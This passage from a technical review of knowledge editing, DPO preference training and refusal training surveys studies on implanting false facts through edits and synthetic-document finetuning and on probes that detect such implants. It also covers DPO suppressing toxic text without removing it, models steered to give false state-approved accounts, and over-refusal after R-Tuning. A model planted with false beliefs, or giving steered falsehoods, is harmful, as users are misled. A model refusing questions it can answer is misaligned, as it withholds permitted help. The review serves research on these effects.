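| ROME | 96.4 / 74.1 | 99.6 / 83.6 | 95.5 / 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 95.0 / 68.5 | 99.7 / 79.7 | 92.9 / 55.2 |

The experimenters made each edit to a fresh copy of the model, so damage from earlier edits can't explain the difference. ROME keeps most of its successes on CounterFact, while MEND loses about two-thirds of its successes on the two question sets. Rewording is a separate weakness, since ROME succeeded on only 45.2% of reworded CounterFact prompts under the usual test, and free generation lowered that only slightly, to 42.0%.

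### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

If a model has learned that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, it should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu and colleagues tested whether models make this error after being edited with nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four sets of facts, making 2,000 edits per set in batches of 100. They also edited the models with "is not English" and tested them with "is".

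In another test, they turned the edited fact into a statement, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked the model whether it was true. Answering requires the same knowledge, but the model has to reply "True" instead of producing "English", the word the edit targeted.

These are the results for AlphaEdit in the Llama model. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of cases in which the model's output matched the target answer. In the second and third of these, the target answer is the wrong response. The last column gives the percentage of statements that the model called true.

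| Facts | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" | Statement called true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 83.0 | 76.5 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 70.9 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 36.2 | 65.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 73.2 | 33.5 |

The other methods gave similar results on the negated prompts. On CounterFact, the edited Llama models gave the new answer after "is not" between 67% and 77% of the time. Qwen2.5 did much worse than Llama on the true-or-false questions. MEMIT had the best CounterFact result among the nine methods, but the model called only 37.3% of the edited statements true. It had given the new answer on 93.4% of the original prompts.

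Liu and colleagues compare these edits to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, where a little meaningless noise makes the classifier label a panda as a gibbon. They suspect that the edit likewise finds a shortcut from "Darrieux" to "English" that bypasses the meaning of the sentence. The way the methods work supports this suspicion, because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The hidden state at "Darrieux" is therefore identical whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit adds the same push towards "English" in both cases, and the model will still favour "English" unless later computation cancels that push.

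However, the study does not establish that editing caused the whole failure, because Liu and colleagues report no scores for unedited models on the negated prompts. Language models may handle "is not" badly in general, and an unedited model might well complete the negated sentence with "French". People also tend to deny what others expect, so in ordinary text the words after "is not" are often closely associated with the subject. The claim that every method collapsed on every set also doesn't fit the Wiki-Counterfact results, where Llama gave the wrong answer after "is not" in only 4 to 8% of cases across the nine methods.

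The true-or-false test has problems too. Liu and colleagues left out statements that a model called true both before and after the edit, but kept those it called true before and false afterwards, which lowers the scores. But the edit should have made every statement true, so a damaged model that answered "True" to everything would score 100%. After editing with EMMET, Qwen2.5 matched the new answer in 38.2% of MQuAKE cases but called 74.1% of the statements true. Adding statements that should still be false would show whether such a score reflects knowledge of the new fact.

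### Bringing the old answer back

An edit can also outweigh the old fact without removing it. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited a model so that it completed "The President of the United States is" with Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden. When they added the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same prompt, the model answered Biden again.

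Xie and colleagues tested seven methods with three kinds of text before the prompt: a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, a repetition of the old answer, and a question like the one about Biden. AlphaEdit's efficacy in Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 100% throughout, but the model returned to the old answer in 72.5% of cases after the summary, 68.2% after the repetition and 34.5% after the question. The figures for ROME were 55.0%, 61.7% and 38.4%. The researchers built the test from cases in which they had already seen this kind of reversal, so the percentages don't estimate how often an arbitrary edit would fail.

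They then copied hidden states from the run with the added text into the run without it. In the early layers, replacing the state at the end of the subject lowered the probability of the new answer. In the later layers, replacing the state at the end of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one, and they traced much of this effect to particular attention components. Some of the effect may come from the model copying the old answer, since the added text names or describes it. But the results are consistent with an edit that adds a route to the new answer without removing other routes to the old one.

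*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* found that ROME, a locate-then-edit method, worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found the largest effects. The paper presented this as confirmation that the model stores facts there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this inference and found that it fails, because the layers where tracing locates a fact do not predict where an edit to that fact will work best. Edits can succeed in layers far from those that tracing identifies.

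An edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, because it doesn't have to erase anything. The subject's hidden state passes through every layer, and a large enough change at any of several layers can make the model output "English", even if that layer contributed little to the original answer, "French". A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the researchers found and rewrote the stored fact.

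If edited facts are weaker than ordinary ones, later training should erase them more easily. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in pretraining. After editing, they fine-tuned the model on web text, unrelated facts, film reviews or instructions. The model consistently retained about 80% of the pretrained facts but generally lost more of the edited ones. Facts edited with ROME were among the least durable, except when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the edits.

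Comparing edited facts with the model's own facts is more informative than testing edited facts alone, but margins could still explain part of the difference. Wen and Zhang chose original facts that the model ranked first by a wide margin, but stopped each edit once its training error fell below a threshold. If the edited facts had smaller margins, that would make them flip sooner. Survival also depended on which layers fine-tuning changed. When Wen and Zhang froze the first 40 of the model's 48 layers during fine-tuning, edits made in an early layer survived as well as the original facts.

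### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues tried to measure directly how closely an implanted fact resembles one learned in pretraining. They call this belief depth and divide it into three parts: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks (generality), whether it keeps to the fact under scrutiny (robustness), and whether its hidden states represent the fact like ordinary knowledge.

They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, usually one at a time, from four groups:

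- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025;
- earlier events that contradict the training data, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane;
- egregious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

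For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it is true, because a single sentence would leave too many consequences unspecified. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the text also has to specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.

They then compared three ways of implanting the facts: prompting, AlphaEdit and synthetic-document finetuning. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and they used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence edits. Synthetic-document finetuning trains the model on invented news articles, textbooks and papers that treat the false fact as true. They mixed 40,000 such documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without precautions like this, the model tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

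The tests of generality gave the model tasks that involved a false fact indirectly. One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The experimenters asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly very hot ovens wear out. A second language model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one. Both prompting and synthetic documents usually carried the false fact into these tasks, although they did less well with egregiously false facts. AlphaEdit did poorly, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest.

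In the robustness tests, the experimenters told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false claim, while models trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it. Some of the trained models tried to persuade their opponent. With six facts implanted in Qwen3-32B, reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens made no consistent difference.

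Egregious errors were the main exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The two tasks give different answers about whether the model "believes" the law, so a margin measured on only one of them would be misleading.

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on the models' hidden states for ordinary true and false statements. It classified most facts implanted with prompts or synthetic documents as true, and the facts they replaced as false. Prompting therefore passed this test, even though the prompted models often backed down when challenged. A stricter probe, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from truths in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, detected most of the falsehoods but missed all the events dated after the training data ends and three of the five earlier events implanted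 with synthetic documents. The probe may respond to quirks of the invented documents, such as their frequent expressions of surprise, so a difference in hidden states does not prove disbelief.

For plausible facts, synthetic documents can produce something close to ordinary knowledge. A mere preference for one answer would not explain the oven code or the maintenance budgets. The comparison with AlphaEdit is less fair, because AlphaEdit changes single associations and was given a description cut into sentences, while the synthetic-document method trained on 40,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues found that the diversity of those documents was a main reason the method succeeded.

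Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid retraining a model for every new fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each preceded by a statement of the fact in a special part of the prompt. They hoped the model would then accept any new fact placed there. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the share of replies that acted on the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

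When a user challenged them twice, these models kept to the false facts less often than models trained on synthetic documents for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward replies that acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised scores on several tests, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. A high efficacy score may also not show that a model learned the fact, because the edit directly optimises the probability that the test measures.

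They also found that models trained on synthetic documents about a single fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral or river. The usual locality scores could miss this side effect. The model trained on many facts at once largely kept this ability. So part of the reason a model appears to hold a false fact deeply can be that it has become more likely to accept invented things in general.

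### Neighbouring facts

Instead of challenging the model, one can ask what else it knows about the same subject. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, propose a score for this called neighbour-consistency belief. It combines how often the model answers the main question correctly, p₀, with how often it answers m related questions correctly, p₁ to pₘ:

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

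The second factor is the geometric mean of the related scores. If the model always names Canberra as Australia's capital, but is right 90% of the time about where Parliament House stands and 40% of the time about where ambassadors live, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. If the model never gets one of the related questions right, the whole score is zero.

Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 facts, each with about eight related facts, and tested whether the neighbour score predicts how well a model resists misleading text. They kept only the facts that a model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. In one test, the model first read a discussion in which other agents gave a wrong answer or talked about a tempting alternative. For Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 16.0% on the facts with the highest neighbour scores (the top 35%) and by 25.7% on those with the lowest (the bottom 35%).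 For the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, the drops were 11.3% and 22.6%. These accuracy figures exclude refusals, which the reasoning model gave more often on facts with low scores.

They also used the idea in training, teaching Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had not learned and then training it to give the same answers when other text preceded the question. Accuracy on the plain question was 93.0%, about the same as the 92.4% from training only on reworded questions and answers. When misleading text came first, accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 30.9% from the reworded training alone. Models with nearly equal accuracy on the plain question can thus differ by a factor of two when misleading text precedes it. Part of the gain may come from a general tendency to ignore context, which would be harmful when the context is right and the model is wrong.

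When an edit inserts a falsehood, it is less clear what the answers to related questions should be. If Darrieux's mother tongue had been English, she might have been born in London, or she might have grown up in France with English parents. A test of neighbouring facts is fair only if the edit specifies such details, as the long descriptions by Slocum and colleagues do. When an edit instead corrects an error, such as a wrong capital, the related answers can be checked against real facts.

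### Narrow uses and a fair standard

Many uses don't require a deep edit. A company may only want its customer-service chatbot to name the new chief executive when someone asks. A locate-then-edit method can attempt this with one sentence and a small change to the weights, and the chatbot doesn't need to be able to defend the answer in a debate. But customers may also ask ordinary questions that name the old answer, such as whether the previous chief executive still runs the company. Similar questions made about a third of AlphaEdit's edits revert in the test by Xie and colleagues. If the company later fine-tunes the chatbot, it should also check that the edit has survived.

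It may also be unfair to expect an edited fact to be perfectly consistent, because a model's original knowledge isn't. Xu and colleagues took 995 questions that an unedited Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Misleading text cut its accuracy on them from 100% to 33.8%. In one example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other agents agreed on Palis. If an edited fact had failed in this way, researchers might have called the edit superficial. Even the strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested failed to recall many facts they had encoded.

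Original facts also collapse under pressure, so a failure rate for edited facts is hard to interpret without the rate for comparable unedited ones. That collapse doesn't show that edited facts are just as good, and they did worse when Wen and Zhang compared the two under later fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues used true facts, both natural and implanted, as controls for their stricter probe. The negation and reversion studies need the same control.

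For negation, this would mean choosing unedited facts with about the same margins as the edited ones and testing both with the same prompts. If an unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French" as often as the edited model completes it with "English", the error comes from how the model handles negation, and the edited fact behaves like any other. If the unedited model avoids this error much more often, the edit has raised the probability of a word without teaching the model the fact.

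## Preference training: changing which answer a model favours

Preference training uses pairs of responses in which people or another model have judged one response better than the other. Developers mostly use it to make chatbots helpful and safe, so the pairs are often not about facts. But if the preferred response is "Canberra" and the rejected one is "Sydney", preference training can shift the log-probabilities just as an edit would.

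In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both steps with a single loss, the quantity that training reduces. Most of the studies below examine their method, DPO.

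### The DPO loss

For a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

loss = −ln σ( β ln [P(y⁺|x) / P_ref(y⁺|x)] − β ln [P(y⁻|x) / P_ref(y⁻|x)] )

P is a probability under the model in training, and P_ref is the same probability under the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before preference training. Each logarithm therefore measures how much more or less probable a response has become. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Rafailov and colleagues started from an objective that rewards good responses and penalises departures from the reference model. A larger value of the constant β makes that penalty stronger.

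Let m be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If the preferred response is the true answer and the rejected one is its only listed rival, m is the margin. The loss then simplifies to

loss = −ln σ( β (m − m_ref) )

Only the change in the margin since the start of training affects the loss. At the start, m equals m_ref and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693, whichever response is ahead. Here is an example with β = 0.1:

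| | Preferred | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −11 | 1 | 0.693 |
| After training | −12 | −16 | 4 | 0.554 |

The margin grows by 3, so the loss, −ln σ(0.3), is 0.554. The loss has fallen even though the preferred response is now e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as probable as before. The loss would be the same if the preferred response's log-probability had risen to −8 and the rejected one's had fallen to −12.

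A uniform change in refusals cancels out of the margin, so it doesn't affect the loss either. Rafailov and colleagues relied on a similar cancellation to derive the loss. For a reward r, the ideal model under their starting objective is

P*(y|x) = P_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for both responses, so it cancels when the loss compares them.

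Under the formula, preference training can make any answer likely if its reward is high enough, because softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, the only value that reweighting could not raise. If "Canberra" had a probability of one in a million, a value of r/β that is 14 higher than for every other answer would make it more probable than all of them combined. We cannot tell from the formula whether to call this learning a fact or favouring a known one.

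### Where the lost probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases like the worked example, where the loss falls but the preferred response becomes less probable. Earlier researchers had attributed this to long responses, multiple training examples or limited model capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models with DPO on a single prompt per run, with one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table gives the preferred token's probability before and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

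| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no"; forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
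| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the tokens that gained probability were mostly variants of "yes" with different capitalization or a leading space. A researcher who scored only "Yes" would see its probability collapse, even though the model's answer had barely changed. When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", some of the probability went to the opposite answer.

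Razin and colleagues trace this to the tokens' vectors in the unembedding matrix, which turn the final hidden state into logits. The most direct way to widen the gap between two tokens' logits is to move the hidden state along the difference between their vectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0), where the first number represents agreement and the second emphasis. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0.5, −1). Adding this to the hidden state changes the logit of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −1.75 and "Yes" by +0.5. "No" gains 1.25 on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains 1 on "No". This happens because "Never" is further from agreement than "No", so moving the hidden state away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes".

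The same problem can make a model refuse less often after training meant to make it refuse more. Razin and colleagues used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a set of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two responses had the most similar hidden states prevented this drop.

A second explanation concerns the downward push on the rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an improbable answer mostly raises the probability of whichever answer is already the most probable. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and one training step of size 1 pushes down the last. Each of the other answers' logits rises by that answer's own probability, so the first answer's logit rises by 0.70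 and the second's by only 0.20. The new probabilities are 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The first answer gains ten percentage points, mostly from the second and third answers, because the rejected answer started with only one.

DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. If the four answers were single tokens and training could set each logit separately, the two pushes together would always make the preferred answer more probable. Training cannot adjust a real model's logits separately, which is why Razin and colleagues saw displacement even with single tokens. In long responses, the two pushes also act on different text once the responses diverge. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that this complicates the effect in practice. They expect the effect to be worst when other models or people wrote the responses, because those responses may be improbable under the model being trained.

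Later work has kept this account but identified a narrower cause. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) examines models that handle images as well as text, and attributes squeezing to an unregulated push to lower the rejected answer's probability, not to preference training in general.

DPO multiplies both pushes by a factor that shrinks as the pair separates. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls only to 0.43 in the worked example. If the rejected answer was already easy to rule out, the remaining push can still do damage. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes new responses at every step, and proposes a score to identify harmful tokens before each update.

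### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

The loss depends only on the change in the margin, so it can fall a long way while the rejected response remains more probable than the preferred one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −15 and the rejected one −5, and training narrows the gap from 10 to 2. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.371, but the rejected response is still more probable. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove that if the rejected response starts ahead by c, the order becomes correct only when the loss falls to −ln σ(βc). At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.313 for a gap of 10 and 0.007 for a gap of 50.

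Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO and stopped where the loss on held-out data was lowest. By then, training had corrected the order of fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly. Most of the publicly available preference-trained models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. On one dataset, four such models scored 53 to 54% when responses were ranked by average log-probability per token, and 40 to 42% when ranked by total log-probability. The scores based on totals were lower partly because people tend to prefer longer responses, which tend to have lower total log-probabilities.

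Reward accuracy, a common alternative score, counts a pair as correct whenever the margin has grown relative to the reference model. The pair in the example would count as correct, although its order is still wrong. High reward accuracy is therefore not evidence that the model's rankings have flipped.

These results come from long chatbot responses, whose log-probabilities can differ by dozens of points. The order of short factual answers is easier to reverse. If "Sydney" leads "Canberra" by 1 in log-probability, the loss only has to fall from 0.693 to 0.644. The findings therefore suggest that reversing the order of the two cities requires little change to the model, and they don't show that DPO would fail to do it.

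Ranking responses correctly is also different from writing good ones. Chen and colleagues measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's own replies. Early in training, this rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the rate fell.

### Toxic text after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied what preference training changes inside a model by training GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, to avoid toxic language. Each layer of the model contains a small neural network that adds a weighted sum of stored vectors to the hidden state. Each vector has a trigger, and the better the hidden state matches the trigger, the more of that vector the network adds.

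To find the vectors that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on comments labelled as toxic or harmless, then looked for stored vectors that pointed in a similar direction. Subtracting one of these vectors from the hidden state made the model's text less toxic, which suggests that the vectors help produce toxic text. They then applied DPO, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

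DPO barely changed the toxic vectors. It made small changes across many earlier layers, which shifted the hidden state so that it no longer matched the triggers well. This bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text but did not remove it. When Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of the triggers by ten, the score rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as it had after DPO.

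A tenfold increase is a strong intervention that might have made the original model more toxic too, so the return to the old score doesn't mean that the increase exactly reversed DPO. Toxicity is also a broad style of writing, and a single fact may behave differently. However, the 2025 comparison by Du and colleagues suggests a similar result for facts in larger models, since the places where a fact influences the answer hardly moved during post-training. If preference training makes a model stop giving an answer, it is reasonable to check whether the answer is still in the model before concluding that it is gone.

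### Preference losses as editing tools

Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*, used a preference loss to edit facts. The new fact is the preferred response, and the model's current answer is the rejected one. For example, an edit might change Lionel Messi's birthplace from "Rosario, Argentina" to "Milan, Italy". Ordinary DPO would lower the probability of "Argentina" after "Rosario", which could damage the model's knowledge of where Rosario is. The adapted method, KDPO, instead gives the model "Milan" and uses the next word it predicts as the rejected word. If that word is "Italy", it matches the preferred word, so their terms cancel and training changes only the city.

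KDPO also generates a new rejected answer after every eight training steps and stops when the model produces the new fact. This guards against displacement because, if the first few steps moved the probability from Rosario to Buenos Aires, Buenos Aires would become the next rejected answer.

After 100 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B, KDPO had an average edit success of 90.2%, compared with 87.7% for FT-M, a fine-tuning method, and 6.4% for ROME, a locate-then-edit method. KDPO also changed fewer unrelated facts, with a locality of 41.7% against 10.6% for FT-M. But its portability, which measures whether the model can use the new fact in related questions, averaged only 40.9%. On a set of deliberately false facts, its edit success was 86.7% and its portability 31.2%. Many edits therefore changed the answer without changing much that should follow from it. The edits don't fully account for the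 low portability, because the test includes questions that reverse the fact, and models often fail these for ordinary facts too.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) used DPO to make Llama-2 write fewer false claims. An automatic procedure ranked the model's responses by how factual they were, using either an external knowledge source or the model's own confidence. After training, a larger share of the model's claims was correct, even on topics the training data did not cover, so it probably drew on facts it already had. The version based on the model's own confidence used no outside facts. However, a model can also raise the share of correct claims by leaving out doubtful ones, as in the Hindi biographies that Srey and colleagues tested. Counting the correct claims would help to distinguish better recall from greater caution.

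Editing can also have a similar effect to preference training. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) compared DPO with an editing method called ProFS on several models, including GPT-2 medium and Mistral 7B. ProFS with 500 pairs of examples reduced toxicity about as much as DPO with 2,000.

The training objective therefore does not show what changed inside the model. Rozner and colleagues used a preference loss to implant false claims that the model was unlikely to have learned, while the factuality study used one to bring out claims it probably already knew. The same caution applies to the margin loss Sanchez used to train the Qwen3 adapter.

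### Fine-tuning on known and unknown facts

If the loss cannot separate learning a fact from favouring a known one, the course of training may help. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted facts by how well Google's PaLM 2-S base model knew them before fine-tuning. For each question, they used ten prompts with different worked examples. With each prompt, they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, 170 answers in all. This gave four categories:

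- highly known: the most probable answer is always correct;
- maybe known: it is correct with some prompts, as when the model names the capital of Belize's Toledo District as Punta Gorda with one prompt and Belmopan with another;
- weakly known: it is never correct, but some random samples are;
- unknown: none of the 170 answers is correct.

They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on held-out questions. The model learned to give the right answers for the known facts much sooner than for the unknown ones. Its accuracy on the held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had fitted most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. With further training it fitted the rest, and its accuracy on the held-out questions fell.

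Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear equation:

test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and u is the same for unknown facts. If half the training set is known and half unknown, fitting only the known half gives a predicted accuracy of about 40.6%. Fitting the unknown half as well lowers the prediction to 36.4%.

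The damage extended to facts the model had known well. After 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, the model answered 55.8% of highly known test questions correctly, compared with 97.5% after the same amount of training on maybe-known facts. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) likewise found that fine-tuning on well-known facts made models more accurate, while fine-tuning on poorly encoded facts made them fail questions they could otherwise have answered.

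One possible reason, from Ren and Sutherland, is that the effect of a training example on another prompt depends partly on how similarly the model processes the two. In their simplest case, a network that learns to label an image of a 4 also becomes more likely to label a 9 as a 4. Training a model to answer "Canberra" could similarly make it more likely to give Canberra as the capital of New Zealand. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes similar evidence from earlier work, in which newly learned answers became much more probable even in irrelevant contexts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies Ren and Sutherland's analysis to models that refuse harmless requests, though only to the first token of the reply.

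These findings suggest that any training that flips a ranking should be measured by how many steps each flip takes and what happens to other facts. Fast flips with little damage to other facts would suggest that the model already knew the answers. But an unknown answer usually starts with a lower probability, so it may take longer to reach the top for that reason alone. A fair comparison would match known and unknown facts by their starting margins. Some "unknown" facts may also be present in the model but hard to elicit, like the Volvo bus that Gemma never named in 1,000 replies. Gekhman and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers and did not test whether DPO behaves the same way.

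## Refusal: not knowing an answer and declining to give it

Training a model to refuse questions it can't answer, or topics it is forbidden to discuss, can also make a true answer less probable. So can narrative steering, which trains a model to discuss a topic but give an approved account instead of the true one. A model that refuses because of a policy or gives an approved account may still encode the fact, so it differs from a model that lacks the answer and has no fact to recover.

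### Choosing candidates that reveal a refusal

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses pairs of questions that differ in a single detail. One pair is "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" The second novel doesn't exist, so a model should decline to answer for lack of knowledge. Another pair consists of a request for a weekly meal plan and a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, which a model may decline as a matter of policy.

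Policies can cover facts as well as instructions. A model asked what soldiers did to protesters in Beijing in June 1989 might reply that it can't discuss the subject. A steered model might reply that the soldiers restored order without harming anyone, which is false. The table gives invented probabilities for three models answering this question.

| Behaviour | "Shot many" (true) | "Harmed nobody" (approved) | "Joined them" (false) | "I don't know" | "I can't discuss this" |
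|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the fact and declines | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Declines by policy | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Narrative steering | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Suppose the candidate set contains only "Shot many" and "Joined them". The margin is zero for the model that lacks the fact, which correctly suggests no preference. The margin is ln 6, or 1.79, for both of the other models, so the comparison does not distinguish policy from steering. Adding the approved account, "Harmed nobody", lowers the steered model's margin to −2.71 and leaves the policy-bound model's at 1.79. To detect refusals of either kind, the experimenter has to include them in the candidate set.

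The reason a model gives for declining to answer may not be the real one. If developers trained a model to claim ignorance of a forbidden topic, it would assign a probability of 0.90 to "I don't know" and still rank "Shot many" well above the false answers. The margin between the true and false answers would then be better evidence of what the model knows than the wording of its refusal.

Nobody can list every possible refusal, but many begin the same way. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, sorted tens of thousands of replies and found that 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies. The probability of that token is therefore a usable estimate of how often this model declines. How well this method works depends on the model, however, and a reply that opens like a refusal can still answer the question.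 Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, made Qwen3-1.7B begin its replies to 30 questions with typical refusal openings. Only about a third of the replies went on to decline, and most of the others gave an answer.

Steering is harder to detect because the model does answer. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) covers nine models with public weights and finds that slanted answers are far more common than refusals on subjects sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen3.5-9B answered all 16 prompts on these subjects, although two answers were short stock statements that a judging model also tagged as similar to refusals. A test that counted only refusals would have rated this model as almost uncensored. Sixteen prompts is a small sample. The steering scores measure framing, and an answer can be slanted without containing a false statement,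 so a high score does not show that the model would rank a false answer above the true one.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) deliberately leaves such cases out. It counts explicit refusals that can be traced to a prompt's political sensitivity, and excludes historical revisionism and selective omission. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), models from Chinese developers often deflect political requests made in Chinese by sending the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. An English-language test would therefore greatly overstate how often these models comply. A deflection may contain neither the true answer nor a false one, so graders need a separate category for it.

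### Training a model to say "I don't know"

The best-known method for teaching a model to decline what it doesn't know is *R-Tuning* (2023). It has two stages:

1. Ask the model questions with known answers, and pick out those it gets wrong.
2. Fine-tune it on the whole set, with a reply such as "I don't know" as the target for the questions it got wrong and the correct answer for the rest.

The original experiments used LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The retrained models were much more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered everything. But the pretrained models also did well on those questions, so much of the improvement came from selecting which questions to answer. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy among attempted answers could mistake this improvement for new knowledge.

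R-Tuning's weakness is its first stage, which counts a wrong reply as proof that the model lacks the knowledge. It would train Gemma to decline the question about the Volvo B58, although a probe on Gemma's hidden states ranked the right answer first. The training can also make a model decline questions that it used to answer correctly, which researchers call over-refusal.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, measured this in Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions in Chinese. They sorted the questions into the four categories of Gekhman and colleagues, and treated the "highly known" and "maybe known" questions, labelled "known" in the table, as ones the model should answer. In half of the tests, they first gave the model ten retrieved documents, none of which helped with the question.

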